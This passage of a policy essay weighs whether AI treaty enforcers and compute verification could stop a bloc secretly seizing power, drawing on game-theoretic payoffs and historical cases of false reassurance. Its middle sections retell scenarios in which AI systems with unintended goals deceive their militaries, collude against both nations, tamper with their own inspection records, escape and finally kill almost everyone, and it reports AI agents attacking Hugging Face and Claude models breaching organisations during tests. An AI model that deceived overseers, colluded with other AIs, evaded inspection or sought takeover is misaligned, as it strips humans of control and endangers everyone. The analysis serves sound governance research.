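Secret control of a treaty enforcer would be worth much more than an army, because whoever had it would control the weapons of all three blocs. A power-maximizing A might therefore be the treaty's most enthusiastic supporter. It could keep its promise to disarm and still take over, because disarmament would leave its own agent in control. Joint training might not prevent this if A's systems were so far ahead that B and C could not understand what those systems contributed. If an executive had planted the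 loyalty several generations of AI systems earlier, A's government might not know about it, and its diplomats would recommend the enforcer in good faith.

Forethought recommends auditing models, training data and code, and recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers. The blocs could similarly use three separately built enforcers and require at least two to agree before force was used. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of secretly serving A, the chance that at least two did would be just under 3 percent. But the chances would not be independent if A's hackers could break into one system as easily as another, or if the three enforcers had a common interest of their own.

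### The treaty AI that betrayed everyone

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, contains the best-known fictional example of such an enforcer. It first describes how one could work without either rival having to trust the other. The two sides design a new superintelligence that must obey their treaty, then gradually replace their existing systems with it. If one side changes its mind when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight both its rival and the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that now obeys the treaty. It could hide a data centre, but once most of its other computers run the new system, that system will help to find the data centre.

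Proponents admit that nobody can build an AI system today that guarantees agreements between rivals. They expect this to be easy once people know how to make a superintelligence follow written rules, because a treaty is just another set of rules.

In the version of the story that ends in disaster, people never learn how to do this. The leading American and Chinese systems, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, both have goals their developers never intended. Each persuades its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. In 2029, after an enormous arms race, the two systems propose a solution. They will design a successor, Consensus-1, that wants both nations to flourish, and it will replace both systems. The Americans replace Agent-5 under international monitoring.

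The compromise is genuine, but it is between the two AI systems. Consensus-1 inherits the goals of both and has no rival. It cures most diseases and ends poverty, and people trust it more with each peaceful week. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

Both countries' AI systems kept quite close to the procedure that Kokotajlo and colleagues had described, and it failed because the systems had more in common with each other than with the people they represented. Duclaux and colleagues worry about this kind of collusion. A method that stops one side from cheating the other does not stop the two sides' AI systems from jointly cheating both.

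In a variation by the same group, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), one American system, Elara-3, really is on its developers' side. The US government has Elara-3 and the hostile Agent-4 inspect each other. They run hundreds of tests in a week, but Agent-4 has already tampered with its own records, and human scientists find the results ambiguous. The Americans decide that Agent-4 is probably dangerous. Most of the Chinese experts remain uncertain but lean towards thinking Agent-4 is the safer of the two.

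Agent-4 escapes, and it and a Chinese system eventually make a secret deal with Elara-3 to divide up outer space. They build a new system, Consensus-1, to enforce both this deal and a public treaty on AI. Consensus-1 does exactly what its designers wanted, but only the highest levels of the American government know the secret terms, and China's leaders learn too late that their own AI has betrayed them. AI Futures Project explains that many leaders accept the enforcer because they think the treaty is narrower than it is, the AI systems can easily trick them, and they see few alternatives to war. B and C could thus lose everything to an enforcer that carried out an agreement exactly, if they had not understood its terms.

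These stories show how such a guarantee could fail, but they don't show that it probably would. Daniel Kokotajlo himself commented that the sudden upheaval and grand treaty in the second story felt a bit too fast and optimistic.

### How reliable must the enforcer be?

*Freeing Thucydides* acknowledges that a jointly trained successor could contain subtle sabotage and that every tool for checking it needs checking too. But it argues that large-scale concealment is difficult, and that rivals need only enough verification to make the agreement better than fighting or falling hopelessly behind, rather than certainty.

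The earlier example of a rising A shows how reliable a guarantee might have to be. B attacked because fighting was worth 4.5 units and waiting was worth 1.45 at most, although an even split for ever would have been worth 5. Suppose an AI enforcer guarantees that split, and the guarantee either holds for good or fails after a year. If it fails, B gets half a unit from the first year and can expect another 0.45 from what A leaves it, or 0.95 in total. B should accept if it thinks the guarantee has at least an 88 percent chance of holding. If B would lose 2 units by fighting instead of half a unit, fighting would be worth only 3. A failed guarantee would then leave B with just its first half unit, because A could demand everything afterwards and B would still rather give in than fight. In that case, B should accept if the chance of holding is at least 56 percent.

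That is a much lower standard than proof, but it assumes that the worst outcome is a bad bargain with A. If the enforcer might instead destroy B, B counts that as a loss of 10 units, and the loss from war is again half a unit, the guarantee needs about a 97 percent chance of holding. Nobody knows how to estimate that probability to within a few percentage points, so the reply is more convincing about ordinary cheating than about an enforcer that turns on everyone.

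Leaders may trust the AI systems anyway. *Freeing Thucydides* suggests that by the time a deal is possible, AI will already run much of the economy and the armed forces. The systems that leaders depend on every day will negotiate the agreement and explain why it is better than the alternative. The argument has some force, because a government that has already handed its army to an AI does not take a much greater risk by letting that AI sign a treaty. It predicts well how leaders will behave, but being used to a system is poor evidence that it is loyal. Officials in *AI 2027* trust Agent-5 for much the same reason.

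### What exists in 2026

The theorems about program equilibrium are proven, and some language models can analyse short programs. Developers also train their models on written rules, which is a first step towards treaty-following AI. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* describe the broader project of law-following AI as a policy proposal, an emerging field of research and a type of technology. An AI enforcer that rivals could safely arm is still conjecture, because nobody can read a large model's intentions from its weights or reliably rule out a sophisticated secret loyalty.

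Some cruder measures would not require trust in any AI. In AI Futures Project's story, the new Consensus-1 needs chips that can run nothing else, and making enough of them is expected to take nearly a year, even with superhuman systems. Until then, governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can use them for training. Inspectors can check this by looking, but they still have to search for undeclared chips, and the shutdown throws the economy into disarray.

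Without such a pause, if A's research sped up as much as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, B could fall too far behind to catch up while the factories were making the chips. A reader of *Freeing Thucydides* objected that the argument works only if AI improves coordination faster than it increases the danger of someone taking everything. The essay replies that as one side neared a decisive advantage, the others would be pushed to negotiate, or threaten, while they still could. It concedes that one side might reach that advantage first.

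B and C may therefore learn something about A from when it makes its offer. A peaceful leader has reason to invite them early to help build the enforcer, while their engineers can still understand the work and refuse to sign. A power-maximizing leader would do better to wait until only its own systems could understand the work.

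## Whether a secret advantage can be detected

Much of the disagreement between the four positions is about how much B and C can see of what A is doing. A's deception works only if it can build a decisive lead before they notice, and they need to notice early if they are to stop A by acting first. Bonds, shields and AI enforcers are of little use if A runs a second, secret programme.

*Verification* means checking that a bloc keeps to a declared limit and has declared everything relevant. It can show what A has but not what A wants it for, and it does not protect A's rivals if A openly outgrows them, as in Tom Davidson's scenario.

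### What a hidden lead is made of

A secret lead could consist of chips, electricity, staff, better methods or a finished model, and some of these are much easier to trace than others.

Chips are easiest to track when they are new, because so few firms can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced lithography machines, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the advanced processors. Chips are harder to track after they are sold. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch matched only 15 percent of the total to specific buildings, so a chip's location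 may be unknown even when its owner is known.

Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so an intelligence service would presumably find more. But in the earlier example of shared off-switches, A secretly kept 5 percent of the world's capacity, which would be about a million chips. Public records do not rule out a hidden stock of that size.

Data centres also need power and cooling, and their cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes them from other large buildings in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite surveillance reliably finds sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and may miss smaller ones.

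Staff could reveal a secret advantage, and AI projects can involve many people. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Such lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain the data centres.

Developing better methods leaves hardly any trace. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding by Peter Barnett that developers could have worked out about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, on fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so A would eventually have to test the promising ones on far more chips. A could store a finished model almost anywhere, since it is just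 a file.

Chips and electricity are therefore the best things to look for, but they become less reliable signs as methods improve. At the threefold yearly improvement mentioned earlier, a dangerous project that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 11,000 after two years and 3,700 after three, few enough to fit in a building too small to find reliably from space. Baker and colleagues accept that no inspection scheme could keep a fixed level of capability out of reach for ever. They see its purpose as monitoring the newest systems, so that everyone else has time to prepare defences.

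### Models that nobody outside has tested

B and C can test whatever A's companies sell, but those companies may be using something better themselves. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes internally deployed models, which do privileged work inside the company whether or not customers can also buy them, from unreleased models, which hardly anyone outside the company can use. People often confuse the two. Outsiders find it especially hard to judge how capable the best unreleased models are, and therefore how far ahead they are of the released ones.

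There is clearly some gap between what an AI company's models can do and what outsiders know. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, which The Next Web described in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Outsiders learned what the model could do because OpenAI wanted them to know. A company that wanted to hide its model's abilities could have kept the manuscripts to itself.

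The gap between the models companies use internally and those they release may well grow. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, while 20 percent expected a public release. One participant thought a company might train a strong model and sell only cheaper ones derived from it. Others expected commercial pressure, leaks and a culture of boasting to bring such systems into the open. These are guesses from a small sample, though the participants know the industry.

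The law does little to expose a secret advantage. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that current rules leave some internal use of AI uncovered, partly because they do not clearly separate exempt research from regulated deployment. A company that uses its best system to speed up its own research may therefore be able to extend its lead without showing the system to regulators or rivals.

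Companies can also be slow to report when something goes wrong. In July 2026 AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, which dated back to April. (The source is Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.)

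Both cases concern accidents rather than a hidden bid for power. They suggest that even an honest leader may report late, because it cannot warn its rivals about something its own companies have not noticed.

### Checking what a bloc declares

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the declared uses of AI computing power match the owner's description and comply with the rules. They must also establish that there are no large undeclared uses, at either known or hidden data centres.

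Suppose A declares a data centre and says it used the chips there in March to train a weather-forecasting system. The inspectors can take parts of the training record, repeat those calculations on computers they trust and check whether the results match. They can then do *compute accounting*, which means estimating how much work the chips could have done that month, for example from the electricity they used, and subtracting what the declared jobs required. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden project, A has kept its word at that site.

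*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing a device where a data centre connects to the outside world. The device would record a time-stamped digital fingerprint of everything that passes in or out. If challenged later, A would have to show that its declared jobs account for exactly that traffic.

Even small errors matter at a national scale. If A owned 45 percent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's total, inspectors whose estimates were off by 5 percent could miss the work of about 450,000 chips. Baker and colleagues therefore think measuring chips from outside suits agreements that can tolerate a fairly small undeclared share.

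Still, Koopmanschap and Barten consider this half of the problem solvable. If inspectors cannot tell what a building is being used for, the agreement can require the owner to switch it off, and the inspectors can easily confirm that it stays off.

### Searching for what it does not declare

Inspectors can check a declared site by visiting it, but to rule out a hidden one they have to search everywhere else. Even if they find nothing, they may have looked in the wrong places. Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge. They will matter even more once AI systems can do most AI research, because a hidden project will then need computing power but hardly any human experts.

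Researchers have given this half of the problem less attention. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that they concentrate on what happens inside monitored facilities. The fingerprinting proposal does not cover undeclared computers.

This neglect matters because a cheater can choose where to cheat. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations at declared sites but only 30 percent at hidden ones, A will use a hidden site and face a 30 percent chance of being caught. Baker and colleagues likewise say that a scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest part.

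The most promising approach is to track the chips rather than search for the buildings that house them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend it because developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites, while nearly all the chips come from a few factories. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, A could hide only the chips it already had, so the search for hidden chips would matter most when the agreement begins. A faction that intended to cheat would have reason to set chips aside before it signed.

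The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty on this basis. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for runs above 10²². Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. Satellites can reliably find only sites about 600 times that size or larger, so governments would have to enforce the limit through sales records, electricity use, informers and inspections at short notice.

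The limit would also allow the small experiments that lead to many better methods, so the draft treaty bans some research as well. Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 ways to check such a ban. One is to look for unfamiliar methods in training runs on A's largest clusters, which inspectors monitor. If A's secret researchers find a better method, they will want to use it on those clusters, and its use there would be evidence that someone has been doing forbidden research. This check fails if A has enough hidden chips to do the large training run in secret too.

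### Which methods are ready

The following table draws mainly on Baker and colleagues and on Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Inspectors visit data centres, count chips and install cameras | Usable now, if the owner lets them in | They have to know where to go |
| Chip tracking | Inspectors follow new chips from factory to data centre | Feasible with today's few factories | It misses chips that a bloc has already hidden |
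| Features built into chips | Chips record what they run or prove where they are | Basic versions exist, but attackers can probably defeat them | The checking bloc may not trust the manufacturer |
| Devices attached to chips | Sensors measure power use or intercept data between chips | Needs research and possibly millions of devices | Estimates are imprecise |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff reveal violations, deliberately or by accident | Usable now | Loyal staff may keep quiet or lie well |
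| National intelligence | Spies, hackers and intercepted messages expose violations | In use now | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they covered needed years of research. They were still hopeful, because inspectors who can enter a data centre often don't need the missing technology. In June 2026 Scher wrote that checks on how chips are used still needed significant research. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of checks, but that a determined cheat could probably get round the technical ones until engineers make substantial progress.

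In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues examined several possible agreements and how states could check compliance. According to IAPS, a research institute whose staff contributed to the report, they deliberately made pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Such pessimism seems right for a treaty meant to restrain a faction that wants to cheat.

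The methods that are ready now depend mostly on people. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than two billion dollars since 2010. Scher proposes similar rewards for people who report secret AI projects, along with asylum for their families.

The chance that a secret project will be exposed depends on how many people know about it. If each has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, a project with 287 staff has a 94 percent chance of exposure within the year, and one with 20 staff has an 18 percent chance. A faction would choose its staff for their loyalty, so the real chances could be much lower, and automation would let it manage with fewer people.

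Interviews have a similar weakness. The CIA and the National Security Agency test all their staff with polygraphs, although scientists have not established that polygraphs screen people reliably. Scher suggests research into better lie detection, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend it because governments could easily abuse it.

Inspections at short notice also have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever used this power.

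### What inspectors might learn

An inspector from B who can tell whether A is cheating may also see how A's best systems work. B could then copy them or choose targets for an attack. Inspections thorough enough to reassure B may therefore reveal so much that A would rather pay for an arms race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, discuss work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this is the main reason arms control is so rare.

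The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal check as one that shows compliance while both sides keep their most important secrets. Some information is fairly safe to share. Baker and colleagues consider a list of data centres less sensitive than a record of what runs in them. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

The blocs could use *confidential computing* to check what a data centre runs. Both sides would first examine the program that runs the test. A would then load its model into a sealed computer, B would add a test, and only a verdict such as "pass" or "fail" would come out. The UK's AI Security Institute has used a version of this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools of this kind could make agreements credible without exposing the secrets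 of states or companies. Attackers can probably break into today's versions, so A would be unwise to trust one with its best model.

B also has to worry about tampering. If A's companies design the chips, any monitoring feature built into them runs on hardware that A controls. Baker and colleagues prefer separate devices that both sides have examined, ideally built to published designs. A may then suspect that B's device is meant to steal secrets or shut down A's computers, so Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any use of a checking device that can also disable chips.

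AI could do some of the inspecting. Scher proposes that an AI read a company's code and report only violations, so that no foreign inspector sees the rest. But the AI would have to resist manipulation, and B would have to be confident that it wasn't secretly loyal to A.

### How much detection is enough

In the payoffs so far, B and C learn nothing while they wait. Now suppose they have a chance d of discovering a takeover attempt in time to stop it, and that stopping it still leaves them with 40. If A is power-maximizing, waiting is then worth 40d to them instead of nothing. Overall, waiting is worth 60(1 − q) + 40dq, which is at least 40 as long as q is no more than 1/(3 − 2d).

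When d is zero, the limit is one third, as before. When d is 0.5, the limit rises to 50 percent, meaning B and C can wait as long as they think the chance that A is power-maximizing is no higher than that. When d is 0.8, the limit is about 71 percent. Late discovery is worth less to B and C, though, and if stopping A at that stage left them with only 20, the limit at d = 0.5 would be 40 percent.

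Detection can also deter takeover attempts. A power-maximizing leader gets 30 if its rivals catch it and 100 if they do not, so an attempt is worth 100 − 70d on average, where d is the chance of being caught. Keeping the peace is worth 60, which is the better option when d is above 0.57. B and C then no longer need to know A's type, as long as A realises how likely they are to catch it.

If AI raises the prize from 100 to 1,000, the probability of detection, d, has to be above 0.97, and no method available today comes near that for hidden sites. As with the bond, much depends on how valuable peace becomes. If peace is worth 900 to A, a d of 0.11 is enough.

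The length of a secret project matters as much as the quality of the inspectors. If B and C have a one-in-five chance of exposing A's project each year, their overall chance of exposing it, d, is 0.49 after three years and reaches 0.57 after almost four. If AI does the research and A finishes in six months, d is only about 0.11.

Several weak detection methods can be strong in combination. If each method has an independent 30 percent chance of exposing a hidden site, three together have a 66 percent chance and six have an 88 percent chance. But whistleblowers, interviews and human spies all rely on A employing people who might talk. If A replaces most of its staff with AI systems, all three become less effective at once.

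### When an alarm is false

B and C will sometimes accuse an honest leader. Suppose that 10 percent of leaders cheat, and that inspectors flag 80 percent of the cheats and 5 percent of the honest leaders. Out of 1,000 leaders, they would flag 80 cheats and 45 honest leaders, so 64 percent of the flagged leaders would be cheats.

With the payoffs used here, B and C should act on such an alarm, because 64 percent is well above the one-third threshold. But more than a third of the leaders they attacked would be innocent. Even then, the inspectors may have been right that there was a hidden data centre, which its peaceful owner had hidden for fear of theft.

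If only 1 percent of leaders cheat, only 14 percent of alarms are correct, and B and C do better to ignore them. A good reputation therefore weakens the checks that would expose a leader who abused it, and a power-maximizing leader who knows this has little to fear from the inspectors.

The natural response to an alarm is to check again. In the first example, a second alarm from an independent check with the same error rates would be right 97 percent of the time. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, and if necessary demand a temporary shutdown of particular computers. This would protect peaceful leaders well if B and C had months to investigate. If A might be only weeks from a decisive lead, B and C might have to act on the first alarm.

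### Does verification have to be nearly perfect?

Katzke and Futerman think it can be far from perfect. They describe the race to superintelligence as a *trust dilemma*, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (The paper's table lists the last two payoffs in the reverse of the usual order, but the argument requires this reading.)

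If p is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. Inspectors could therefore make holding back the better choice by raising a state's confidence that the other will hold back to 12 percent.

The required confidence is so low because Katzke and Futerman believe a race would be ruinous even for the winner. It could start a war, produce an AI that nobody controls, or give a few people so much power that democracy would not survive. A state that expects a race to be nearly as bad as defeat loses little by trusting the wrong rival. In the payoffs used here, however, B and C can get 40 by stopping A early, so they need to be at least two-thirds confident before they wait without inspections.

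The argument also assumes that neither state wants to dominate. Katzke and Futerman say they model states that care most about their own survival. A power-maximizing faction values winning alone much more highly. If it gets 20 instead of 2 for racing alone, it will race whatever it expects the other side to do. Imperfect verification may therefore be enough for two frightened but peaceful states. To restrain a faction bent on takeover, d must be high enough that cheating isn't worth the risk, which is very hard to achieve when the prize is large.

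Katzke and Futerman also doubt that anyone could keep a superintelligence project secret. It would need enormous data centres, power supplies and supply chains, and even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, leaked to the Soviet Union. The argument is strong for a project of that size, but they concede that secrecy would be easier if developers could spread the work over many sites or use much less computing power. In 2025 Baker and colleagues noted growing success in spreading training over many small clusters.

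### The agreements of autumn 2026

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI after a summit in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Americans call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese statement uses "AI".

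Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. These questions remained open on 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

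The channel between the two governments could still be useful. If one of A's systems escapes and attacks B's power grid, both governments want B to know that it was an accident, and that shared interest can make A's warning believable. But B hears only what A decides to report, and a leader with a secret project will not disclose it.

Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. China might then learn how American companies test their models, but it would not see any of the models. Washington has made clear that it does not want the talks to go much further. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science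 and technology director, rejecting any "globalist scheme of control".

In November Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The American news service VOA reported that no written statement from the talks includes this. Even a written promise would be hard to check from outside, because a missile launched by software may look the same as one launched by an officer. Kitsch Liao, an analyst interviewed by VOA, warned that commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

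The other new commitments come from American companies. On 29 September Trump and six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Earlier that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting embedded outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

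None of these arrangements lets a rival government check anything. The embedded evaluators come closest, because they might see models that the companies have not released. If they published what they found, China and competing companies would learn something. But the pledges, as reported, give a foreign government no say in choosing the evaluators and no right to see their findings.

For now, a rival's chance of detecting a secret lead depends on its own satellites, hackers and informants, and on what the leading side's companies choose to publish. Inspectors could count chips in known data centres without new technology if governments let them in. Neither government offered such access in its September statement on the dialogue.

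## What past cases of true and false reassurance show

Governments have often promised each other restraint, and in some cases we now know whether they were telling the truth. The cases here differ in whether the promise was true and whether rivals believed it. They come from diplomacy and arms control, where most lies concerned weapons that somebody could count or test.

### Hitler's peace speeches

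On 17 May 1933, less than four months after becoming chancellor, Adolf Hitler told the German parliament that he wanted peace. According to a press report, *Hitler's Speech*, he offered to destroy all Germany's weapons if other countries destroyed theirs, and said Germany had already disarmed. He could have made this offer whether or not he wanted peace, because it committed him to nothing unless France disarmed too, and he could expect France to refuse. After the war, defence lawyers at a Nuremberg trial submitted *Extracts from Hitler's Speech to the German Reichstag, 17 May 1933* as evidence, presumably to show why people had thought him peaceful.

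Germany soon gave its neighbours reasons for doubt. It left the international disarmament conference that October, brought back conscription in March 1935 and sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland a year later. Hitler hid his rearmament for only about two years. He could hide the extent of his aims for longer, because each step could pass as correcting an unfair peace treaty. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France let him take the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia, after he called it his last territorial demand in Europe.

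On 30 January 1939, Hitler claimed in *Hitler's Address to the Reichstag on the Anniversary of Coming to Power* that Germany had merely realised the right of ten million Germans to self-determination, and added, "The Reich does not pose a threat to anyone." Historians introducing another edition, *Excerpts from Hitler's Speech before the first "Greater German Reichstag"*, write that German preparations for war had by then entered their critical final phase. Six weeks after the speech, German troops occupied Prague. Most of the people they now ruled were Czechs, so self-determination for Germans could not explain the occupation. At the end of March, Britain guaranteed Poland's independence.

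So Hitler's rivals learned his aims from a takeover, nearly six years after the first speech. Some historians doubt that British leaders trusted him even at Munich, and think they mainly wanted time to rearm. That would fit the earlier illustration, in which B and C may wait despite strongly suspecting A if stopping it would do them enough harm.

### The Soviet germ weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and transfer of biological weapons. Britain's draft had also banned research and provided for verification, but American and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions, according to CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland. The Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1975 and claimed to have no such weapons.

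By then the Soviet Union was already building a new weapons programme behind a civilian front. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) describes how the Soviet leadership founded Biopreparat in 1973 and 1974. It had 52 sites and supposedly worked on medicines and biotechnology, but civilian work was never much more than 15 percent of its activity. At its height it probably employed at least 50,000 people, and the Ministry of Defence had perhaps another 15,000 at its own germ weapons sites. At least nine sites could each produce hundreds of tons of agents such as plague, anthrax and smallpox.

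This many people could keep the secret partly because few of them officially knew it. CISSM describes a system of cover stories in which local people heard that an institute did civilian work, some staff learned that it did defensive military research, and a very small group had clearance to know about the weapons. At Vector, an institute that studied viruses, 30 of the 4,200 employees had that clearance. The KGB, the Soviet security service, ran two departments in every institute.

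These figures allow a rough check on the earlier calculation about secret AI projects, which assumed that each person had a 1 percent chance of exposing the project each year. If the same share of Biopreparat's 50,000 staff had clearance, about 360 people knew what the work was for. In the fifteen years from 1974, one insider exposed the programme to the West. That is one exposure in 5,400 years of service, or a yearly chance of about 0.02 percent per person. At that rate, a project with 287 staff would have about a 5 percent chance of exposure each year, instead of 94 percent. The true rate may have been lower still, because people without clearance may also have known. A senior Biopreparat scientist remarked that only a child could have failed to understand the work's purpose.

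An accident almost exposed the programme in April 1979, when a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts that Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. That year a senior British official still called the biological threat nebulous. Davis explains that Western governments had closed intelligence desks and lost their experts because they thought only nuclear weapons really mattered.

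The United States became more suspicious. *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (Dybvik, 1992) reports that from 1984 the US government told Congress every year that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty. But it had no right to inspect anything, and Soviet diplomats replied to its complaints by accusing it of harming the treaty. The deception therefore worked for most of the time it lasted, even though the Americans did not fully believe it, because they could do little on suspicion alone.

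Detailed evidence came in October 1989, more than seventeen years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. According to CISSM, Britain and the United States kept the matter quiet because they did not want to weaken the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, any further. When they complained privately in May 1990, he first promised to find out and then denied that the weapons existed. British and American experts first visited Biopreparat in January 1991, and their hosts lied about what they were seeing. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, banned the programme in April 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Russian officials confirmed in September that it had existed.

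Even after this admission, Russia did not become fully open. In a joint statement, published in the State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), the three governments promised visits to military sites, with sampling and interviews, "on a reciprocal basis". Russian negotiators then insisted on settling rules and definitions first, and demanded access to American military medical laboratories abroad. In 1999 Davis wrote that the capability of the Russian Ministry of Defence's old sites remained largely unknown.

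Gorbachev does not easily fit either type of leader. While he denied having germ weapons, he was making large and genuine cuts in other forces. CISSM reports that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, discussed a timetable for destroying the germ stockpiles in 1986, but that the military and Biopreparat kept winning extensions. A 1990 memo to him about the programme contained disinformation. B and C might likewise face a leader who is sincere about most things, lies about one, and does not know everything his people are doing.

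The Soviet Union received a sincere promise from the United States, which gave up offensive biological weapons in 1969, finished destroying its stocks in 1971 and invited senior Soviet officials to see the converted sites. Davis writes that Moscow did not believe the Americans would be so foolish as to abandon a working capability. Until 1971, American agents were also feeding Moscow false hints of a continuing secret programme, which may have added to its doubts, though CISSM found no mention of these hints in the available Soviet documents.

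CISSM instead attributes the Soviet decision to the chance to get ahead by cheating once the American programme was gone. If Davis is right, better proof of American sincerity might have kept the Soviet programme small, but if CISSM is right, it would have made cheating more attractive.

### North Korea's mismatched plutonium

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985. This obliged it to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) within 18 months, but it did so only in April 1992. On 4 May it sent the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and sites. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) reports that North Korea also showed the agency less than 100 grams of plutonium and said this was all it had separated, in a single operation in 1990. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported the foreign minister's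 assurance that the IAEA "will be able to see anything it likes".

Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and separating it leaves radioactive waste. If the plutonium and waste come from the same operation, their mixtures of isotopes, which are variants of the same element, should match. The IAEA's laboratories found that they did not. Its director, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the plutonium and waste were "like two gloves which don't match", so there had to be other plutonium and other waste somewhere (IAEA, 1993). The analysis also suggested that plutonium had been separated in several operations instead of one. But it could not show whether the missing plutonium weighed grams or kilograms, and several kilograms are enough for a bomb.

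American satellite pictures suggested where the missing waste might be. In September 1992 two IAEA officials visited what their hosts called a one-storey building. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping now hid. At another site, somebody had covered an apparent waste store with earth, removed the road and planted trees. Blix said that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Similarly, a finished AI model is easier to hide than the data centre that trained it.

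The laboratory had exposed the false declaration within months, but this did not force North Korea to cooperate. It refused to let the IAEA take samples at the two sites, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's board found it in breach. The next year North Korea removed the fuel from its reactor in such disorder that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the fuel's history. When the United States proposed sanctions, North Korea said they would mean war.

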